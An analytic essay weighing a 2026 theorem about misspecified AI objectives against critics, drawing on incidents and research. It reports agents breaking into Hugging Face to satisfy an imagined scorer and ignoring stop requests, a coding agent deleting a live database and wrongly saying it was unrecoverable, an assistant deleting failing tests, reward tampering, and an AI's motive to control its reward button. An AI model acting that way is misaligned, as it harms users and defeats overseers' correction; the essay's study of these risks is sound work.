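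Capability alone doesn't explain the incident either. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt estimates in a summary of the full report that Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of it. Some of this difference may reflect how many agents OpenAI ran with each model, but training probably mattered too. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environments, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

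Similar behaviour on a smaller scale is fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The rate of such incidents is unknown because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

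### Failing at a goal and succeeding at the wrong one

An agent can do the wrong thing because its objective is flawed, because it lacks the skill to achieve a good objective, or because it has learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The last case, called goal misgeneralisation, occurs when two goals earn the same reward during training but lead to different behaviour later.

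Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for taking parcels to reception, and in every training building reception is next to the front door. The robot might learn to take parcels to the front door. In a building with reception on the third floor, it would plan a route, avoid people, open doors and leave the parcel at the entrance. Its skills still work but its goal is wrong. A robot that set off for the third floor and got lost would have the right goal but navigate badly.

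| Failure | Reward in training | What the agent does | Likely effect of more capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Correct | Tries to reach the right result and fails | Less harm |
| Misspecified objective | Flawed | Skilfully does what the reward favours | Possibly more harm |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Correct | Skilfully pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training | Possibly more harm |

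The distinction matters for the March 2026 theorem, which assumes that the agent maximises the proxy its designer wrote. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised maximises something else. One could apply the theorem by treating the learned goal as the proxy, but the designer would then have to ensure that the learned goal contains enough information about the true reward, which even a perfect reward function would not guarantee.

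The Hugging Face agents don't fit neatly into one row. The benchmark was flawed because it contained impossible tasks and its scorer accepted strings that the agents had obtained by cheating. But an agent that knew the scorer and cared only about its score would have submitted its string on the first day and stopped. These agents continued because they were trying to satisfy a stricter scorer they had imagined. OpenAI traces their unauthorised communication to training in which it had allowed other agents to cooperate, so the communication looks like a learned habit carried into a setting where it was unwelcome.

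Here, the agents would have done less harm if they had known more. They were skilled enough to break into a company but mistaken about the one fact that would have made the break-in pointless. The theorem's agent never makes this kind of mistake because it knows its environment perfectly. Real agents can be very skilled in one respect and seriously ignorant in another, so greater capability can make them either more or less dangerous.

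### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 when nearly all the error comes from variation between attempts.

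In one version of the measure, an answer to a multiple-choice question with four options is a row of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences between that row and the correct row.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
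| Right 70% of the time, each wrong option 10% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, SWE-bench coding problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held among attempts at the same question. The longer half of those attempts had more erratic errors than the shorter half, despite similar accuracy.

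Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on all kinds of questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

To study optimisation directly, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

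That conclusion is a weaker challenge than it may seem to the idea that capability makes misspecified objectives dangerous. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful misspecification, so their experiments provide little evidence about the case the March theorem covers. They divide bias into a part that comes from the model failing to match its training objective and a part that comes from the objective failing to match what people want. They worry that as capability grows, variance and the first part may both approach zero while the second remains. They therefore see the results as a reason to give higher priority to research on reward hacking and misspecified goals.

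In the table, the model that is right 70 percent of the time makes the fewest errors but has the highest incoherence. When errors are scattered among the wrong options, reducing their number lowers the squared bias faster than the variance, so incoherence rises as the model improves. The share of errors that are erratic can therefore grow while the number of erratic errors falls.

Erratic actions can also serve a consistent aim. Hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face incident tried different approaches, abandoned them, got in one another's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop. A measure that compared their actions would record high variance, but most of them were working towards the same result. The incident shows that long-running agents can stay coherent enough to do something seriously unwanted. OpenAI reports that the agents used an unusually large amount of reasoning, and Hägele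 and colleagues found that errors were least consistent under that condition. The incident doesn't refute their study, which used older models and mostly much shorter tasks.

### Damage by mistake

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. The deletion didn't help with the task or improve the agent's score on any plausible measure. The agent deleted the data because it had access to a live database and made a bad decision.

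Similar actions can have different causes. More skill would probably have saved Lemkin's database. But *ImpossibleBench* quotes a developer whose assistant deleted the test file when the tests failed, and more skill might not have prevented that. If the assistant's aim was to have no failing tests, the deletion achieved it, and a more capable assistant might have hidden the deletion better.

Many agents together can also break something that none of them would break alone. Shortly before the Hugging Face attack, agents at OpenAI used an internal service for installing software so heavily that it stopped working. The outage did not help the agents, who relied on the service to communicate. They were skilled enough to exploit the service but apparently did not know how much traffic it could handle.

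Moderately capable systems could conceivably do much greater harm this way. An agent with access to something important, and a way to damage it faster than people can react, could cause a disaster by mistake without making long-term plans, hiding its intentions or resisting being switched off. Even the Hugging Face agents showed little strategy in dealing with humans. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer, and they left a detailed record of their reasoning.

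Whether mistakes add up to a catastrophe depends heavily on whether they happen together. Suppose 1,000 agents each control one part of a network, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about ten parts fail, and operators may be able to repair them. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If the agents are instead copies of one model and share a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of being triggered that day, the expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 1 percent chance that every part fails at once.

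In the terms of Hägele and colleagues, variance causes the scattered failures and bias causes the simultaneous ones. They confirmed, with groups of up to 32 attempts, that combining attempts reduces variance but not bias. An operator who combines attempts to make agents more reliable may therefore prevent most of the small accidents but not the large one. Communication between agents can have a similar effect, because it spreads one agent's decision to the others. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart mostly made the same choice once they could read the same messages.

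### Enough skill to do damage, but not enough to avoid it

The danger from mistakes may be greatest at an intermediate level of skill. Suppose the path in the earlier example, with ten exact steps and 20 options at each, now leads to the controls of a live system. An agent chooses each step correctly with probability p. If its objective favours damage, it does the damage whenever it reaches the controls, which happens with probability p¹⁰. If its objective is correct, it does damage only by making a serious mistake once it is at the controls, and we can assume the probability of that mistake is 1 − p.

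| Chance of getting a step right | Damage with a wrong objective | Damage by mistake with a correct objective |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (random choice) | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 11 trillion |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.1% |

When the objective is correct, the danger peaks when the agent gets about 91 percent of steps right and then falls, but when the objective is wrong, the danger keeps rising. The agents in the middle rows are dangerous under either objective, and someone who saw only the damage might not be able to tell whether the objective was wrong.

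The numbers in the top row are low because the agent has to gain access to the controls itself. If an operator gives it access, as happened with Lemkin's database, an agent with a correct objective does damage with probability 1 − p, so the least skilled agent is the most dangerous. However, operators usually give access only to agents that seem competent, and they give those agents more work. If an agent that errs 1 percent of the time gets 100 times as many tasks as one that errs 10 percent of the time, it will cause ten times as many accidents.

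Current agents seem to lie in these middle rows, though we can't measure p from the incidents. The Hugging Face agents were skilled enough to reach systems that weaker agents could not have, but lacked the judgement to realise they had no reason to be there. Better hacking skills would have made them more dangerous, while a better understanding of the scorer would have removed their reason for the attack. Experiments that raise general capability, like those of Pan and colleagues, can't separate these two effects. Separating them would require agents with the same access and objective that differ only in hacking skill or only in their understanding of the scorer.

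## Whether the conditions hold for AI systems being built

Unlike real agents, the agent in the March 2026 theorem knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy reward. A warning about a real system therefore needs four premises. The system must pursue outcomes under a fixed objective, the objective must contain too little information about what people want, the system must become capable enough to reach extreme outcomes, and correction must come too late. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all four at about 41 percent. A confident prediction of catastrophe on these grounds requires near-certainty about every premise. Rejecting one premise rules out only this route to catastrophe, and there may be others.

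### Does a deployed system pursue outcomes?

Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial pipelines produce. The theorem does not depend on whether programmers write the objective in code, derive it from a written constitution, or learn it by fitting a neural network to people's choices between pairs of outcomes.

This claim is about objectives, but companies deploy agents. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that companies often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early and then deploy it with frozen parameters. Such a system does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective after deployment. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work. *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar distinction between the success metric that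 shapes an agent and the target states it acts towards. Once training stops, an agent only chooses actions, whereas a person keeps learning what to aim for while acting.

The claim about pipelines also seems too broad for chatbots. A person who compares two answers sees only the answers, not what happens when somebody follows the advice, so the resulting reward scores actions. If each answer is instead treated as an outcome, attainability is 1 because the model can produce any answer it selects, and the theorem requires only enough information to identify a single safe answer. The requirement becomes enormous only when the reward depends on later events that are hard to bring about, as it would if a developer rewarded a coding agent for how its software performed over several months.

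### Reward as a goal or as a training signal

Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind the power-seeking theorems, disputes the idea that trained agents pursue their reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on his blog, he says reward changes a network by making the computations that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing the rubbish and the bin at those moments, so the reward strengthens its tendency to clear rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no reason to press the button. It may have a reason not to, because pressing it could train the robot to care about the button and stop clearing rubbish.

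Turner argues, against a common view, that selecting agents that earn high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every training environment, for instance, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

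Turner's essay mainly concerns one family of training methods, and not everyone accepts its conclusion. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner says he had not understood in 2022 that language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, because they have read about it. Training could therefore reinforce an existing thought about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

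Turner's main evidence is Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner treats cheating on coding tests separately, since a model can look for an unintended way to pass without caring about the reward signal. He concedes that researchers can't yet reliably tell these motives apart, because they can produce the same behaviour.

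If Turner is right, the reward function that a company writes is not the proxy reward in the theorem. But his robot still pursues a future in which the rubbish is in the bin, which is a consequentialist objective that omits nearly everything people care about. His argument implies that we should examine the objective the system pursues instead of the reward function, which is harder because nobody wrote that objective down.

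### Learned optimisers and bundles of habits

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, study the case where a trained network has its own objective. They call it the mesa-objective, as opposed to the base objective that the training algorithm uses to select the network. After training, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective. A mismatch between the two objectives can cause goal misgeneralisation, as with the delivery robot that learned to take parcels to the front door.

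Not every trained network has a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible plans or outputs for one that scores highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Whether a given network is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and the researchers consider the conditions that produce optimisers very poorly understood.

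If a network does contain such a search, freezing its parameters offers little protection, because the search still happens when the network runs and further training can no longer change its objective. Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues more than the titles of their work suggest. They all deny that a trained system must pursue its training reward, and they accept that it could competently pursue something else.

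Correcting the reward may not prevent this. According to *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, developers can teach a model to cheat on tasks even when outcomes are labelled perfectly, and training it on documents about reward hacking can also induce cheating. The written objective could then contain all the information the theorem requires while the system acts on a different objective.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that real systems will resemble the theorem's agent. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so any physical system can only approximate it, and useful systems may not come close. Grace imagines a "weak pseudo-agent", a household robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do so or trying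 to become a more consistent maximiser. She argues that if strong maximisers tend to cause unwelcome side effects, customers will have a reason to prefer weaker systems, much as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules.

This is a more serious objection to the first premise than Turner's. Imprecise maximisation alone doesn't exempt an agent from the theorem, because the proof of its bound also works for an agent that chooses badly among attainable outcomes, as long as the proxy is its only guide to which outcomes are good. The theorem doesn't apply to Grace's robot because it repeats movements its designer selected rather than choosing among outcomes. Those movements can be safe for reasons that aren't part of any objective.

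Current agents seem to lie somewhere between a bundle of fixed reflexes and a long-term maximiser of a single objective. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days inventing ways to satisfy a scorer they had imagined, while OpenAI was testing them, not training them. Fixed reflexes would not produce that behaviour. But no single objective explains the agents' aim well, and the incident is poor evidence that they were maximising anything over the long term.

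### How much do language models already know about human values?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *Value is Fragile* that omitting just one component of human values could ruin the future. As Grace summarises his example, an agent that knew everything except the value of avoiding boredom might repeat one perfect moment for ever. She objects that this shows what happens when a component is missing entirely, and reveals little about the smaller errors that training is likely to leave. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image-generating networks trained on many photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, while a network that learns from a great deal of human behaviour may not.

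The comparison with faces works for typical outputs but not for extreme ones. Generating an ordinary face is different from searching for the image that another network scores as most face-like. In a 2015 paper that Marklund and colleagues cite, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found images that people could not recognise but that neural networks classified with high confidence. A network's knowledge can therefore be good enough for ordinary use and still be a bad target for a strong optimiser.

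Grace's second objection does not depend on faces. People's values differ even after reflection, so leaving the future to an AI whose values lay within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving it to another person. The designer therefore has to hit a region of values, and nobody knows how large it is. In the theorem, a larger region would mean that more outcomes are safe and the proxy needs fewer bits.

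In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that human values have turned out to be easier to specify than MIRI expected, since GPT-4 can tell people which outcomes are good almost as reliably as an ordinary person can. A developer could use such judgements as the objective. Barnett stresses that he is not accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he grants that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well. He also expects evaluating an action to be easier than generating it, and accepts that GPT-4's good conduct does not immediately show that smarter systems will be easy to align.

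The theorem's agent pursues whatever proxy it receives, so a model that supplied an accurate proxy would solve the problem the theorem describes, even if getting a real agent to adopt that proxy remained difficult. The usual reply, that knowing about values differs from caring about them, is therefore not a defense of the second premise.

A better reply is that "human values" can mean either the answers people give when asked, which GPT-4 predicts well, or what people would want after much longer reflection. Marklund and colleagues define the true reward as the specification a designer could write given enough time, which is closer to the second meaning. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

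An ordinary person's reliability may also be too low. Suppose a model judges both good and bad outcomes correctly 999 times in 1,000. If one outcome in a hundred is good and the outcomes arrive at random, about 91 percent of those it approves are good. If only one in a million is good, the figure falls to 0.1 percent, because mistaken approvals far outnumber correct ones. It would be lower still if an agent searched for outcomes that the model mistakenly approves. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest when the agent proposes the kinds of things people already do, many of which are acceptable.

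### Do training data count towards the required bits?

In the theorem, any information the proxy carries about the true reward counts, whatever its source, including internet text that affects the proxy. This matters because human feedback alone conveys very little. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so 300,000 choices supply at most about 37 kilobytes. A reward model built on a language model can also use what the language model has learned about people from its training text.

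A reward model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 2 terabytes of information. If a safe objective for the coding agent needs millions or billions of terabytes, as the informal estimate suggests, no reward model of this size could be one, however good its training data. If it needs only 625 megabytes, the more modest estimate, it would take up about 0.03 percent of the model's capacity. Nobody knows which estimate is closer for a real task.

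Pretraining also undermines the theorem's assumptions. Text describes how the world works as well as what people want, so a proxy derived from it will carry information about the environment, which the theorem excludes. A reward model that encodes which outcomes are plausible can concentrate on those, and would need far fewer fallbacks. Alternatively, one could treat the training text as known to everyone before the designer began. The designer then has less left to convey, but the rewards of similar outcomes are no longer independent, because the text reveals patterns in them. Applying both treatments to the same text would count its benefit twice.

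People have written a great deal about blackouts and fraud, but much less about situations that only a superhuman agent could create. The training text might therefore contain more bits than the bound requires and still leave the agent's preferred outcome in those situations to chance. Barnett's argument makes the second premise doubtful for familiar tasks, but the premise remains fairly plausible for agents that go far beyond them.

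### Can agents reach extreme outcomes?

Marklund and colleagues say, without arguing for it, that humanity is likely to build systems more capable than people in virtually all domains. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. Their claim is about the consequences of extreme capability, so a critic can accept it and still doubt that AI will reach that level soon.

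Grace questions how much power intelligence brings. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because people inherit earlier discoveries. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann, a famously brilliant scientist, among them. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society. It might also lack money, legal rights and people's trust, and some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance.

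She also doubts that most goals make taking over the world worthwhile. Controlling the world might help a person find romance, but it would take so much effort that nobody considers it. Likewise, an AI system that maximises Amazon's market share might persuade people to buy far too much without killing them ever becoming its best strategy. A system whose goal concerns only the near future has even less reason to start a long campaign for power.

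However, developers can run many copies of an agent, and copies can form something like a society, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. In 2022, Grace already thought AI systems would probably be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing recorded knowledge, and she considered the total amount of AI labour an open question. Few companies then used agents that could act on live systems for days, so her doubts about whether agents would become common have held up less well than her doubts about world conquest.

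The theorem also covers catastrophes short of world conquest, because it concerns outcomes that are bad by the standard of whatever environment the designer has modelled. The coding agent on the energy grid could cause a catastrophe without any interest in ruling the world, and most of Grace's counterarguments do not apply to this case. But a society can usually recover from even a terrible blackout, and the case for the third premise weakens as the predicted catastrophe grows. The power grid example is therefore not enough to defend the premise for human extinction.

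Grace's last argument replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout the case for existential risk. Corporations pursue goals, surpass any individual in ability, and have aims that do not match human values, yet people do not usually regard them as an existential threat. She recognises that corporations may differ from AI systems in relevant ways, for example because they consist of people who can restrain them. Employees can refuse an order, and legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it. If such correction is the main reason corporations remain tolerable, the comparison supports correction as a safeguard more than it supports doubt that capability makes mismatched aims dangerous.

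### Can correction come in time?

Developers already correct objectives as they find faults in them, but Marklund and colleagues object that nobody can list every possible failure in advance.

How much this matters depends on how many failures outscore the intended result, and on how many are reversible. Suppose the agent always takes the highest-scoring failure that the designer hasn't yet patched, and each failure has a 1 percent chance of being irreversible. With ten such failures, the designer has about a 90 percent chance of patching them all before an irreversible one occurs. With a thousand, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. But if every patch also removes 99 similar failures, a thousand failures take only ten patches and the chance returns to 90 percent. The argument from an endless list of failures is therefore strong only if fixing one failure doesn't help prevent others, which is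 the theorem's assumption about rewards in another form.

Marklund and colleagues propose that the agent keep learning about the designer's preferences while it works. It could receive the designer's comments on its actions, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn what people want by observing the environment. Such an agent no longer has a fixed objective, so the theorem does not apply to it. This does not prove that the agent is safe, and they leave the question of when continual updating would avert a catastrophe to future research.

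Continual updating, like patching, works only if the agent acts slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't interfere with their response. Turner's rubbish-clearing robot shows how interference could arise. It avoids pressing the reward button because that would change its goals, but the same reasoning gives it a motive to stop people from changing them. Quintin Pope, quoted in Turner's essay on TurnTrout, remarks that such an AI would probably want control over the button for this reason. An agent that learns from a designer's reactions might also find it easier to influence those reactions than to improve the results.

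A developer can test a frozen model and be fairly sure that its parameters will be the same next month, whereas an agent that keeps learning may change after passing a test. But every copy of the frozen model repeats its mistakes until the developer releases a replacement, so the danger depends on how much harm the model can do before then.

Pope and Nora Belrose are more optimistic about control. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which Marklund and colleagues cite as an example of disagreement about the risk, they argue that developers can inspect and change every part of a network, which nobody can do with a human brain. They also expect AI systems to learn human values easily. This access is a real advantage over the methods people use to influence one another. But developers can read every number in a network without understanding what the numbers do, and the investigators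 at OpenAI struggled even with transcripts in ordinary language because there were too many of them.

Companies may also fail to act on what they know. If Anyone Builds It cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers knew about and downplayed flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system before two crashes killed 346 people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cutting corners often helps a company compete, and they consider even the more cautious AI companies reckless. The two cases show that a known fault can go uncorrected for years, and that the public can eventually discover the fault and survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect the same outcome with superintelligence.

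### What imitation gives up

The theorem would not apply if a developer trained a system to imitate people instead of rewarding it for outcomes. An imitator has no incentive to loosen the grid's safety thresholds unless a human engineer in the same position would do so.

A designer who trains an AI to imitate people can no longer ask for results that people do not know how to produce. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a designer using a consequentialist objective can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find it, whereas an imitator of cancer researchers will suggest roughly what those researchers would have suggested. This loss is smaller than it sounds if the developer can run thousands of fast, tireless imitators, because much scientific progress consists of ordinary steps that someone has to take. But the loss is large if the cure requires a step that no researcher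 would think of.

Imitation isn't perfectly safe either. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing from human behaviour at each step has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a departure. After the first departure, it may face situations that its human examples never covered. People also pursue outcomes, so a network that learns to predict them might learn to do the same. Hubinger and colleagues note that optimisation could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system. An imitator's goals would at least resemble human ones, so they would probably be nearer than an arbitrary optimiser's goals to the acceptable region that Grace describes.

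Explicit rules are another deontological option. A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as a list of failures, because a capable agent may find a harmful action that the list omits. A list of permitted actions avoids this problem but makes the agent less useful. For example, allowing an agent only to correct spelling in the grid's documentation would keep it from causing a blackout, but also from preventing one.

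Developers usually train a language model to imitate human text, then reward it for good answers or completed tasks. The imitation stage provides less reassurance the more the model's final behaviour depends on rewards for completed tasks.

### What each side should concede

Even if the theorem is sound, it does not cover the frozen language models now in use unless they act on a fixed objective of their own, which remains unproven. It assumes that human preferences have too little structure for a machine to learn them efficiently, so it cannot be used to show this. It also does not support the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares about every team using modern methods, because it does not cover imitators, rule-followers or agents with continually updated objectives.

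Sceptics also have to concede that good conduct by present systems is weak evidence about stronger systems with the same objective, since a flawed objective can be helpful under light optimisation pressure and disastrous under heavy pressure. Both sides would have predicted GPT-4's behaviour, so it doesn't favour either. Those who agree with Turner that reward is not the target should accept that a learned goal needs the same scrutiny as a written one and is harder to read.

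The theorem and its critics both support abandoning a popular alignment strategy, which is to capture what people want in a loss function and then get the AI to care only about that. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Turner called maximising an objective an unnatural or improper frame for alignment, and CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises his later case against the strategy. A proof that almost no fixed objective is safe to maximise is a further reason to abandon it. Developers who continue with it, by rewarding agents for the results of ever longer tasks, make the first premise more likely to hold and weaken the sceptics' best reply.
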